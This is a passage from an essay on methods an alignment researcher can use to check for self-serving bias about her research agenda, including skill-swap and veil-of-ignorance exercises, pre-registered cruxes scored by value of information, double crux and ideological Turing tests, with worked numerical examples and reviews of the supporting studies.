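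Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, asked 469 people about real conflicts in their own lives or those of close friends. On a five-point scale, Americans scored 3.74 for a friend's conflict and 3.58 for their own. Chinese participants scored 3.97 and 3.92, a gap that could be chance. The difference between the two countries' gaps could also be chance, so the study doesn't show that the effect is specifically American. The effect was small even among Americans. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a close friend's trouble can feel like one's own, so thinking about it would add little distance. If so, Ruth should advise a stranger in the skill-swap test rather than a close colleague.

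Grossmann and Kross related their results to construal level theory, which links psychological distance to more abstract thinking, but that theory is also in some doubt. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 of the theory's published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. This weakens one explanation of Solomon's paradox more than it weakens the finding itself.

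Ruth faces a further difficulty because she has to judge both herself and Jonas. Most of this research compares people who judged themselves with different people who judged someone else. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* repeated an earlier experiment in which people rated themselves as less predictable than others. It found the gap when separate groups judged themselves or someone else, but found no support for it when the same people judged both, which suggests that people correct the inconsistency once they can see it. Ruth might lower her estimate of interpretability to match her advice to Jonas, or change her advice to match her estimate, and the second correction produces a false pass.

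Advising someone else does not remove specialty bias. The urologists and radiation oncologists favoured their own treatments when advising patients, and a researcher advising Jonas may favour their own agenda in the same way.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member of that society they will be. In the reverse skill swap, Ruth similarly judges the research agendas as if she lacked the skills that tie her to one of them.

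In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019), people who first reasoned behind a veil of ignorance later made choices that did more good in total. One choice was where to donate a real $200, and according to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), one option would cure an American of blindness. The veil group first imagined having a one in three chance of being an American who benefited and a two in three chance of being an Indian who did. They were more likely than other participants to choose the Indian charity.

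Imagining someone else's position isn't enough to produce this effect. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some participants imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which gave them an equal chance of being any of the ten people. Others imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to take other perspectives and think about probabilities, but the group with equal chances was more willing afterwards to have cars save the larger number of people.

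In the skill-swap test, Ruth should therefore imagine drawing her new skills from everyone who might join the field, not only from people like her. Suppose she were equally likely to become any of ten researchers, nine with Jonas's fit and one with her own. Her expected fit would be 3.2 for interpretability and 2.9 for agent foundations. Multiplying these by the importance scores gives 19.2 and 29, so she should want the field to recruit for agent foundations even though she belongs in interpretability.

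The experiments in the 2021 paper come closer to testing for rationalization, because some participants had a personal stake. Participants considered a hospital with one ventilator left, a 65-year-old patient who had arrived first, and a 25-year-old who had arrived moments later. Among participants aged 60 or over, 62% of those who first imagined an even chance of being either patient said it was acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger one, compared with 33% of those who skipped this exercise. The answers of participants under 31 hardly differed, at 62% with the exercise and 66% without it. So the exercise had its largest effect on the people whose interests were most likely to sway them. The older groups were small, with 73 and 37 people, and these figures exclude participants who failed a comprehension check. With those participants included, the older groups' figures were 55%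 with the exercise and 33% without it.

But Huang and colleagues told their participants how long each patient would live and asked only what would be right. Ruth has to supply the importance scores herself, and motivated reasoning may already have distorted them. If she gave an agenda a 12 when it should have a 6, ignoring her skills for an hour will not correct the score.

People behind a veil don't always favour the greatest total benefit either. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), participants in a tree-harvesting game chose a rule for an AI assistant, which could either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible for the group. In four of five studies, people who didn't yet know their own position were more likely to choose to help the worst off than those who did. In the remaining study, the researchers replaced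 the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect. If Ruth changes her mind behind the veil, she learns that her position was affecting her judgment, but not that her new judgment is correct. The way she describes the agendas may also influence it.

People tended to keep the choices they made behind the veil. In the largest of these studies to report the comparison, participants later moved to a position where they would gain by switching rules. Of those who had chosen to help the worst off behind the veil, 66% kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position when they chose. Ruth can do a similar check after the exercise by considering her own skills again and seeing whether she still accepts the importance scores she gave without them.

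None of these experiments used the skill-swap test itself or involved researchers choosing an agenda. They make it plausible that swapping positions reduces some self-serving bias, but they can't show how often the test would produce false passes or false alarms.

### How the test goes wrong

The most obvious weakness is that Ruth invents both Jonas and her advice to him. She can make him bad at everything except theory, which lets her advise him against the agenda without considering its importance, or she can make him only slightly different from herself. She also has to guess how productive he would be on an agenda she may barely know. A colleague can limit how much she invents by choosing the person for her, for example by giving her an anonymized description of a recent applicant.

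Importance and fit are also hard to score separately. Ruth can think of ten promising interpretability projects and only one in agent foundations. She may conclude that interpretability has more to offer, when the difference comes from how much she knows about each. If she then raises her fit score for the same reason, she counts her familiarity twice. It helps to score importance by what a researcher of average ability is likely to achieve on each agenda. That estimate should still include what she knows about a method's successes and failures.

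Ruth's advice may also serve her interests. If she leads a team, she wants good recruits, and an agenda that attracts more people brings its early researchers more citations and influence. She then gives up nothing by saying that everyone should work on it. A researcher competing for limited grants has the opposite incentive and may find reasons to send talented newcomers elsewhere. That advice could be mistaken for doubt about the agenda when the researcher just wants fewer rivals.

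False alarms can also come from better motives. Ruth might send Jonas to agent foundations because it has more jobs, because he needs a visa, or because she thinks the field should spread its bets. None of these reasons shows that she overrates interpretability. She can recognize these cases only if she writes down her reasons along with her recommendation, so the test ends by comparing reasons as well as answers.

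### Using advice already given

Ruth can best fix the test by replacing the imagined advice with advice she has already given to real people. She can search her email for the last ten or fifteen newcomers who asked her what to work on, and note each person's skills, what she recommended and why. She wrote those messages before she thought of running the test, so she couldn't have adjusted them to pass it.

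If she recommended interpretability to the strong programmers and other agendas to the mathematicians, her advice fits a belief in comparative advantage. If she recommended it to nearly everyone, she should estimate how important interpretability would have to be to justify that advice, and check whether she can defend the estimate. If she has been telling funders that interpretability is the top priority while privately steering able newcomers to other agendas, the private advice is probably closer to what she believes.

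However, many of the people who write to an interpretability researcher will already want to do interpretability, and Ruth may have encouraged them out of politeness. The most useful cases are people who were undecided, could have done either kind of work, and were never going to join her team. If she finds only two or three, she can offer to advise a few newcomers through a mentoring programme, and write down her importance scores before she meets them.

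## Stating in advance what would change your mind about the agenda

Ruth's old emails can show whether her advice is consistent, but if she has fully convinced herself of an inflated importance score, her advice will be consistent and still wrong. She can learn more by writing down, before the evidence comes in, what would change her mind about the agenda's importance, and then seeing how her belief responds. A sound importance claim rests on facts about AI, so some discovery about AI should be able to overturn it, whereas a rationalized claim suits her whatever anyone discovers.

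### Writing a usable crux

A *crux* is a factual question whose answer would change someone's view of whether an agenda matters. Many researchers could name one, but they often word it so that no evidence could count against their agenda. Ruth might say, "I'd change my mind if interpretability stopped being promising." This commits her to nothing, because she decides what counts as promising and when to check.

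Suppose that after the skill-swap test, Ruth is still 70% confident that interpretability matters more than agent foundations. One of her reasons was that people can't tell whether a model is deceiving them without looking inside it. To test this, an outside lab could train 20 models to pursue hidden goals. One team of auditors could inspect the models' internals, while an equally skilled team, given the same number of hours, could only talk to the models. If Ruth is right, the first team should find many more of the goals.

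| | Weak crux | Strong crux |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is interpretability still promising? | Will the team with access to internals find at least five more hidden goals than the other team? |
| Date | None | 31 December 2027 |
| Who settles it | Ruth | The laboratory, from a list of goals it sealed beforehand |
| Ruth's belief after "yes" | Not stated | 90% |
| Ruth's belief after "no" | Not stated | 40% |

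The strong version is a real crux because a "no" would lower her confidence that interpretability matters more to below 50%, so she would stop believing it. She should also write down what happens if nobody runs the experiment by the date. A sensible rule is that she must then find another crux and can't count the missing result in her favour.

### Making the numbers agree

Ruth also has to estimate how likely each answer is. Her belief today has to equal the average of her two possible later beliefs, weighted by their chances. Otherwise she expects to change her mind in a particular direction, and should do so now. If she gives "yes" a 60% chance, her numbers are consistent, because 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, which is her belief today.

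This rule exposes a common excuse. Suppose Ruth says that a success would show that interpretability works, but a failure would only show that the tools need improving. Her confidence would then be 90% after a success and still 70% after a failure, which averages 82% when weighted by the probability of each result. Her confidence today can't be 70% unless a failure would lower it.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people who disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 to look for near-term questions whose answers would change their forecasts. One sceptic saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised this meant their current forecast was too low, and raised it.

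### How much an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux by its *value of information* (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast on the main question. They measure forecasts with a log score, the logarithm of the probability someone gave to what actually happened. Write U for the main claim and c for a "yes" to the crux. Then

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U)),

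where P(U|c) is the probability of the claim after a "yes". KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability *p* has moved from an old one *q*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

With logarithms to base 10, Ruth's move from 70% to 90% scores 0.051 and a move from 70% to 40% scores 0.083. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives a VOI of 0.064. Learning for certain whether her claim is true would have a VOI of 0.265, so the experiment gives her 24% of the maximum. That figure is invented, and it is generous compared with the institute's study, where at least half of the people in each camp had a question worth 5 to 10% of the maximum or more. Nobody will ever announce whether interpretability mattered more than agent foundations, so for Ruth the measure shows only how far her stated belief would move.

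A precise question is still a poor crux if either answer would leave your belief almost unchanged. Suppose Ruth had instead asked whether NeurIPS will accept at least twice as many interpretability papers in 2027 as in 2026. The question has a date, and anyone can settle it by counting. She gives it a 50% chance. If the number doubles, she would conclude that the field is recognizing how much interpretability matters, and she would be at 71%. If it doesn't, she would conclude that the work is even more neglected than she thought, and she would be at 69%. The VOI is about 0.0001, roughly a six-hundredth of the value of the auditing experiment.

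The notes to the study's data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, describe "Eve", a forecaster who put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She thought there was a 15% chance of destructive AI-assisted cyberattacks before 2030, but her estimate of catastrophe would have stayed at 3% if they happened, so the question's VOI for her was zero. Another question asked whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem by 2030. Its median VOI among the sceptics was also zero, so at least half of them expected the answer to tell them nothing about the risk of catastrophe.

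It is a warning sign when a researcher says a question would change their mind but can't describe an answer that would. A zero doesn't prove that someone is rationalizing, since Eve may be right that cyberattacks provide little evidence about catastrophe.

### Finding a crux with someone who disagrees

Ruth may struggle to think of facts that would count against her own agenda, but a critic of the agenda probably won't. *Double crux* is a method for resolving disagreements from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B, about which they also disagree, such that each would change their mind about A on learning that they were wrong about B. In CFAR's example, the dispute is over school uniforms, and B might be the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge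 one another by their clothes.

The two people first make the disagreement specific by defining their terms and using numbers where possible. Each then lists their own cruxes separately, so that neither anchors on the other's ideas, before they compare lists. When they find a candidate, they imagine learning the answer and notice whether they would really change their minds. Ruth could picture an email saying that the auditors who looked inside the models did no better than the others. If her first thought is that the auditors must have been incompetent, she hasn't found her crux yet. If B is still too vague to investigate, they look for an underlying question, and repeat this until they reach one they can research or test.

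CFAR recommends the method from experience and reports no experiment comparing it with ordinary discussion. It calls its instructions for finding cruxes the weakest part of the technique. It also admits that some people have no single crux, and might instead have eight reasons, any five of which would be enough to support their view. A researcher in that position may be unable to name one fact that would change their mind, so failing to name one is not always a sign of rationalization. They can still say how much losing each reason would lower their confidence.

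Rosenberg and colleagues' second measure, *value of discrimination* (VOD), puts a number on what double crux is looking for. It is the amount by which two people should expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. Suppose Ruth discusses the auditing experiment with Lena, the mathematician, who works on agent foundations:

| | Ruth | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 60% | 20% |
| Belief now that interpretability matters more | 70% | 20% |
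| Belief after "yes" | 90% | 60% |
| Belief after "no" | 40% | 10% |

To measure their disagreement D, add the two divergences, KL(Ruth ‖ Lena) + KL(Lena ‖ Ruth). Then

VOD = D now − [P(c) × D after "yes" + P(not c) × D after "no"].

Ruth and Lena also disagree about P(c), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. Ruth's odds of "yes" are 1.5 and Lena's are 0.25, which gives odds of 0.61, or a 38% chance. Their disagreement is 0.485 now and would be 0.233 after either answer, so the VOD is about 0.25. This is a double crux, because a "yes" would move Lena to Ruth's view and a "no" would move Ruth to Lena's.

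Real pairs shouldn't expect to narrow their disagreement this much. Ruth and Lena's gap would shrink by 40%, from 50 percentage points to 30, whereas one of the best near-term questions in the institute's study would have closed only about 5% of a typical pair's gap. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two people would probably disagree less already.

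VOD can also be high when one person has nothing to learn. In an example from the same study, Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bob puts it at 1%, but would agree with Alice if AGI arrived. Alice thinks AGI is 99% likely to arrive, and Bob thinks it is 1% likely. The VOD is about 0.5, although finding out whether AGI arrives can't change Alice's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Ruth could likewise have a productive conversation with Lena about a question that tests only Lena's beliefs, so a researcher checking for rationalization should look at their own VOI first.

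### Does committing beforehand help?

The usual argument for writing cruxes down early is that people otherwise adjust their standards to fit the answer they want. In the best-known experiments on this, reported in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to judge male and female applicants for jobs such as police chief. Participants decided that the job required whichever credentials the man had, rather than seeing the man and the woman as having different strengths. When participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

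A researcher could also judge agendas by whatever standard favors their own. If interpretability produces striking demonstrations but few guarantees, someone who works on it could conclude that the field needs demonstrations. If agent foundations had produced the demonstrations instead, the same person might have concluded that the field needs guarantees.

But the hiring result has not replicated well. When researchers repeated the police-chief experiment with a larger sample about 15 years later, male evaluators favoured the woman, and candidates' gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Evaluators who considered themselves especially objective did shift their criteria, but in the woman's favour. Attitudes may have changed since 2005, or participants may have guessed what the experiment was about. The replication weakens the evidence for the bias, but it did not directly test whether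 committing to criteria in advance reduces it.

Ebersole (2019) tested whether committing to a standard in advance reduces bias, in a large study of parents and people who expected to have children. The participants read about studies that compared day care with home care, using different methods and reaching different conclusions. People who hadn't committed to a standard favored the method whose results matched what they already believed. This bias disappeared among those who had said which method was more valid before seeing the results.

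A further analysis of these data complicates the link with rationalization. Some participants believed that home care was better but used day care or planned to, so they had reason to hope that the research would favour day care. They judged the studies according to what they believed, not what they hoped, contrary to the result of an earlier, smaller experiment. So a researcher who bends the evidence towards an agenda may do so because they expect the agenda to be right, rather than to protect their career. Committing in advance should help in either case, but if Ruth breaks her commitment, that alone doesn't show why she did.

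None of these participants was judging a research agenda. The evidence supports setting the standard in advance, but it doesn't show how often this would catch a researcher rationalizing the claim that their agenda is important.

### When to write it, and when the answer has to come

Ruth has to write her crux before she has any idea of the result, which means before pilot experiments as well as before publication. If she has already heard that auditors find internals useful, she can choose a threshold she knows they will reach. Sending the crux to Lena on the day she writes it takes little effort and keeps Ruth from quietly editing it later.

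Ruth also needs the answer early enough to use it, and VOI doesn't account for the wait. In the institute's study, the question with the highest median VOI among the forecasters most worried about AI was whether the world economy would grow explosively by 2070, with output at least 15% above any earlier year's. Its VOI was more than twice the next question's, but a "no" can't be confirmed until 2070. If Ruth expects to spend ten more years on alignment, an answer that takes eight years can guide only the last two.

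Another drawback of questions like "Will anyone achieve this by 2035?" is that they can be answered yes at any time but can't be answered no until the deadline, so until then Ruth can say that success is on its way. A scheduled experiment avoids this because its result comes on the same day whether it succeeds or fails. If the fact that matters most won't be known for decades, Ruth can ask what she would expect to see within two years if it were true, and use that as her crux. The answer will usually be less informative, since it is only indirect evidence about the later fact.

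### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could understand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs, and in 2024 released a large public collection of them called Gemma Scope. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al.) explains why.

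The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts not seen in training. It compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to read the answer directly from the model's internal activity. Probes did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors built from a small number of SAE features did worse, especially on those prompts. The team then tested an obvious excuse, that its SAEs had learned from the wrong kind of text, by training new ones on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. The team concluded that SAEs are still useful for some purposes but probably won't transform interpretability, and that the field may have invested too much in them.

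This was a good question because it compared the favoured method with a simpler alternative on a practical task. The team also tested its excuse instead of just offering it. But the public record before the announcement shows only that the team had invested in SAEs, not what result would have changed its mind. The post presents the reason for the test together with its result. It contains no dated forecast, no threshold fixed in advance and no account of what the team would have concluded from a narrow win. The team therefore argued publicly that the task was a fair test of SAEs only after it knew the result. It may well have agreed on this privately beforehand, but outsiders can't check.

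The direction of the change is still some evidence against rationalization, because the team was criticizing a method it had spent years on. That is hard to explain as a defence of past work, although people who want to move on also have a reason to criticize what they did before.

The case also shows why researchers have to state which claim a crux tests. SAEs did badly, but linear probes, which also read a model's internals, worked very well. Someone who had written only "I'll think less of interpretability if SAEs fail" would have had to lower their confidence in interpretability even though another interpretability method had succeeded.

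### How stated cruxes mislead

Researchers can protect an agenda by choosing a crux that is unlikely to count against it. Ruth could promise to change her mind if someone proved that neural networks are impossible to interpret, knowing that nobody will. Or she could choose an experiment that she is 95% sure will succeed, and say that a failure would lower her confidence in the agenda to 32%. Although that would be a large drop, the experiment's VOI is only 0.007, about a ninth of her original crux's, because she thinks failure is so unlikely.

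The VOI depends on Ruth's estimate of the odds, which may be too optimistic, so she should also ask Lena for hers. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate a version of VOI that combines how much each answer would change one side's belief with the other side's estimate of how likely that answer is. If Lena gives the experiment only a 50% chance of success, the VOI rises to 0.067, almost ten times Ruth's figure, and they have found something worth betting on. If Lena also thinks success is nearly certain, Ruth needs a harder test.

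If the auditors with access to internals win easily, Ruth learns something about interpretability but little about her motives, because she would have welcomed that result whether or not she was rationalizing. The check tests her motives only if the result goes against her, which she gives a 40% chance, so it's worth having several cruxes that don't all depend on the same result.

Ruth can reinterpret bad news when it comes, partly because people imagine different events when they read the same words. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic pictures a trivial case that only technically counts. The two could seem to disagree about what a "yes" would mean, yet react identically to the same event. Ruth can leave herself less room to reinterpret the result by stating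 what she would believe after each of several scores, such as no extra goals found, three, five and ten, instead of only after a "yes" or "no".

She also needs to state which way each answer would move her. One forecaster in the study, who put the risk of catastrophe at 60%, would have dropped to 3% if evaluators found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The forecaster reasoned that a system that openly showed these abilities was probably on our side. The typical forecaster in each camp would have become more worried. Either reading is possible, so a researcher who waits for the answer before interpreting it can choose whichever reading is more comfortable.

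But some reinterpretations are correct. The hidden goals might have leaked to one of the teams, or half of the models might have failed to learn them. If Ruth had to follow her crux even then, she would abandon a sound belief because of a broken experiment. Before the experiment starts, she can list the problems that would invalidate it, and ask Lena to check for them before either of them sees which team won. If Lena finds none, Ruth should move to 40% and save any later objections for the next experiment.

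## Stating a rival agenda's case well enough to pass as a supporter

When Ruth claims that interpretability matters more than agent foundations, she is comparing an agenda she knows well with one she may know only superficially. If she has been rejecting a weak version of agent foundations that nobody holds, her ranking means little, however carefully she chose her cruxes. She can find this out with an *ideological Turing test*, in which she writes the case for agent foundations as though she believed it, and people who do believe it try to distinguish her text from ones by real supporters.

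### Where the test comes from

In the Turing test, a judge converses with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea to political views in a June 2011 post on Econlib. Paul Krugman, another economist, had said in an interview that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives couldn't explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet on the opposite. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan wanted to compare only people in the same field, because we learn little when an economist can't explain a philosophy they never studied.

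Readers started trying the test within days, but they signed their entries. One of them pointed out under a follow-up post on Econlib (2011) that this was bound to bias the judging, because everyone knew the writers' real politics.

The psychologists Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972) had run a similar test four decades earlier, which Caplan later described on Econlib (2013). They recruited students who were "hawks" or "doves" on the Vietnam War and had them write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements written for their own side. Both groups rejected more of the statements that opponents had written, mostly for being too extreme. Hawks found 16 of 40 statements by doves too extreme, compared with 11 of 40 by fellow hawks. Doves found 9 of 40 statements by hawks too extreme, compared with 8 of 40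 by fellow doves, so the hawks described their opponents almost as well as the doves described themselves.

Dawes and colleagues had two explanations for the exaggeration. People may find moderate opinions harder to take in, or they may exaggerate an opponent's position because that makes it easier to dismiss. Only the second is motivated reasoning. If Ruth fails her test, she'll have the same trouble identifying the cause, since a caricature written out of ignorance can look just like one written out of self-interest.

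### How well people imitate their opponents

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people to write arguments about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, with 100 people on each side of each topic. Everyone gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the arguments on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Ten raters from each side judged every argument.

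Brand and colleagues set two standards for passing. An argument met the absolute standard if a rater from the imitated side chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative standard if its rating was at least as high as that side's average rating of its own members' arguments, rounded to the nearest point.

| Writers | Side they imitated | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
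| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Against vaccines | For vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| For vaccines | Against vaccines | 49% | 54% |
| Brexit supporters | Brexit opponents | 46% | 64% |
| Brexit opponents | Brexit supporters | 44% | 66% |

By the absolute standard, vegans look much worse than non-vegans at imitating the other side. But non-vegans rated even other non-vegans' arguments only 4.49 on average, while vegans gave fellow vegans' arguments a 6. After rounding, the relative pass mark for imitating a non-vegan was 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A 71% pass rate can therefore reflect a low pass mark, so anyone who runs such a test needs to find out how supporters rate one another.

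People who passed also thought better of their opponents, though how much better depended on the standard for passing. On veganism, 70% of those who met the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who didn't. The figures were 58% and 56% by the relative standard. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant. The vaccine study didn't measure this.

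People who said they often researched the topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. By the absolute standard, vegans and non-vegans who did more of either were less likely to pass. Brand and colleagues had thought that vegans and people who refuse vaccines might do better than average, because minorities hear the majority's case all the time, but found no such advantage. So Ruth shouldn't assume that she understands agent foundations because she has read about it for years, and Lena shouldn't assume that working on a less popular agenda has taught her the case for a popular one.

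The raters in this study said only whether they agreed and did not try to identify the impostors. The team had also edited the texts. When a writer called opponents "idiots" who think a vaccine will make them magnetic, the team removed the insult and put the rest in the first person. This kept the raters from noticing who had written what, but it also hid some of the clearest signs of a writer's contempt for the other side.

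In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols tested whether people could spot political impostors. They asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican. A random half had to pretend to belong to the other party, and writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 people read 16 statements each and earned money for correctly guessing whether the writers were pretending. The readers did no better than chance, even on statements that claimed to come from their own party.

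The writers predicted what share of readers would believe them, but their predictions were unrelated to how well they did, which is a reason to be wary of grading yourself. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did.

The test may have been too easy. A statistical model correctly classified statements as real or fake about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed in ways that readers missed. Most Americans can also recite both parties' positions on abortion, but few can do the same for two alignment agendas. Mastroianni mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, and suggests that longer texts or live questions might expose more impostors.

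### A version for alignment agendas

The *Ideological Turing Test* entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, describes the usual format, in which an audience reads a mixture of genuine and imitation essays. An alignment version could work like this:

1. Lena organises the test. She finds four agent foundations researchers to write and ten others to judge, none of whom has worked with Ruth.
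2. Ruth and the four supporters answer the same prompts in about 1,000 words, under the same time limit.
3. Lena removes names, formatting and references to the writers' own papers. She leaves any sarcasm in.
4. The judges read the texts separately. For each one they give the probability that a supporter wrote it, say how far they agree with it, and mark the passage that most affected their answer.
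5. Lena compares Ruth's scores with those of the four genuine texts before telling anyone who wrote what.

Judges who know there is exactly one impostor will look for the oddest text, which may belong to an eccentric supporter. *Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!*, a LessWrong post, describes a way to avoid this. One coin flip decided whether each text came from a vegetarian or an omnivore, and another decided whether it was sincere. Lena could recruit several interpretability researchers and have a coin decide which agenda each one argues for, so that judges can't work out how many are impostors.

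In a small field, the judges may recognise four of the five texts from arguments their colleagues often make at workshops. They could then identify Ruth's by elimination, without finding anything wrong with it. Lena can ask the judges to report any text whose author they recognise, and leave out those answers.

Supporters also disagree among themselves, and most will probably accept the most common reasons. By repeating those reasons, Ruth could outscore a real supporter who makes an original argument, so the judges' comments matter as well as their scores. If three judges separately write that her text leaves out the main reason they work on agent foundations, Ruth learns something useful even if the other seven believed her.

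### What ten judges can show

Consider the simplest scoring, in which each of ten judges reads one genuine text and Ruth's, and says which is the imitation. If seven of them pick Ruth's, it's tempting to conclude that she failed. But people who were only guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time:

P(7 or more of 10) = (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 0.17.

The real figure is probably higher, because all ten judges read the same two texts. If Ruth's contains one clumsy sentence, they may all react to it, so their votes would be fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

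A pass is even weaker evidence. Suppose that Lena will count the test as a fail only if guessing would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. With ten judges, at least nine must pick Ruth, because eight or more would do so by luck 5.5% of the time. If Ruth's understanding is shallow enough that each judge has a 70% chance of spotting her, at least nine will do so only 15% of the time, so she would pass 85% of such tests. To catch her 80% of the time, Lena would need nearly 40 judges, which may be more than she can find.

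Lena can learn more from ten judges by showing each of them all five texts and asking which author is most likely the impostor. A judge who guesses has only a one in five chance of picking Ruth, and if all ten guess, the chance that five or more pick her is only about 3%. Lena can also repeat the test with other genuine texts, so that the result doesn't depend on which supporters happened to write.

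### Prompts that a summary can't answer

"Why does agent foundations matter?" is a poor prompt, because anyone who has read an introduction can answer it. Ruth might write that agent foundations offers mathematical guarantees where experiments offer only evidence. Supporters might nod at this, though some of them may care less about guarantees than about understanding what it means for a system to have a goal at all. Better prompts ask for things that introductions leave out:

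- Which popular argument for agent foundations do you think is wrong?
- What has made you less confident in the agenda, and why are you still working on it?
- Where do you disagree with another supporter, and what would settle it?
- If you had two more researchers for a year, what would they do, and how would you know they had failed?
- An interpretability researcher tells you that theories of ideal agents don't describe neural networks. What do you reply?

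The last one is the hardest for Ruth, because the objection may be her own. If she has never heard a good reply to it, she will have to invent one, and supporters can tell her whether they would ever give that answer. After the written round, judges could question the writers by text chat for half an hour, as Caplan first proposed. Follow-up questions are harder to prepare for than an essay.

*On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a much stricter version. The writer must withstand long questioning by experts, answer every counterargument the writer would use against the view, leave out nothing relevant, and avoid making either side look irrational. According to the post, only someone who actually agrees with the view could pass. If that's right, Ruth can't use the strict version as a pass mark, because it would fail everyone who disagrees, even for good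 reasons. She can still use it to find questions, by listing her own five best objections to agent foundations and seeing how many she can answer as a supporter would.

### Writing without a language model

The Democrats and Republicans in Mastroianni's experiment wrote in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A 2024 paper was titled *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, and models have improved a great deal since. Ruth could ask one to argue for agent foundations as a committed supporter would and have a polished essay within a minute. The judges would then be testing the model's understanding of the agenda instead of hers.

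So Ruth has to write unaided, preferably offline and with Lena in the room. The genuine supporters must do the same, or judges could pick out Ruth's text because it is the only unpolished one. She can study with a model beforehand, just as she can read papers, because she will still be writing from her own understanding.

Lena can also include an essay written by a language model among the others. If the judges accept it as readily as the genuine texts, the prompts are probably too easy, and Ruth's passing means little. Models are less promising as judges. When Mastroianni's team gave 48 of their statements to ChatGPT in May 2024, it accepted even more of the fakes than people had. A current model might do better, but Lena would have to check it on texts she already knows to be genuine or fake.

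### Arguing the other side can change the arguer

Taking the test may change Ruth's opinion. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 students argue about contentious policies such as abortion law. A random half argued against their own view. Some wrote an essay and others debated by anonymous chat. They earned more if fellow students found them both persuasive and sincere.

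Students who wrote for the other side moved 0.91 points towards that side on a five-point scale of agreement with the policy, and those who debated for it moved 0.61. About two weeks later, 0.73 and 0.50 points of those shifts remained. Students who wrote in favour of their own view hardly moved. But by the follow-up, students who had debated for the other side hadn't moved detectably further than those who had debated for their own.

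Students felt warmer towards their opponents after both writing and debating, but two weeks later the effect of writing had faded, while the effect of debating remained. This comparison is shaky because Gamba and colleagues ran the debates first and the writing sessions in a later semester, around the 2024 presidential election, and only 13 of the students who wrote for the other side answered the follow-up.

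Students whom the judges found sincere didn't change their minds more than the others. So the ability to pass as a supporter seems to be separate from being persuaded by the arguments, at least over a few weeks.

If Ruth changes her mind after the test, the change will be hard to interpret. The students changed their views after 25 minutes of preparation, and people who spend time coming up with arguments for a view tend to persuade themselves of it, even if it's wrong. Before she starts, Ruth should write down her confidence that interpretability matters more, which is 70%. If her confidence is 55% afterwards, she should be able to name the argument that changed her mind. If she can't, she can write an equally long case for interpretability a week later and see whether her confidence goes back up.

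### Has anyone tried this on alignment views?

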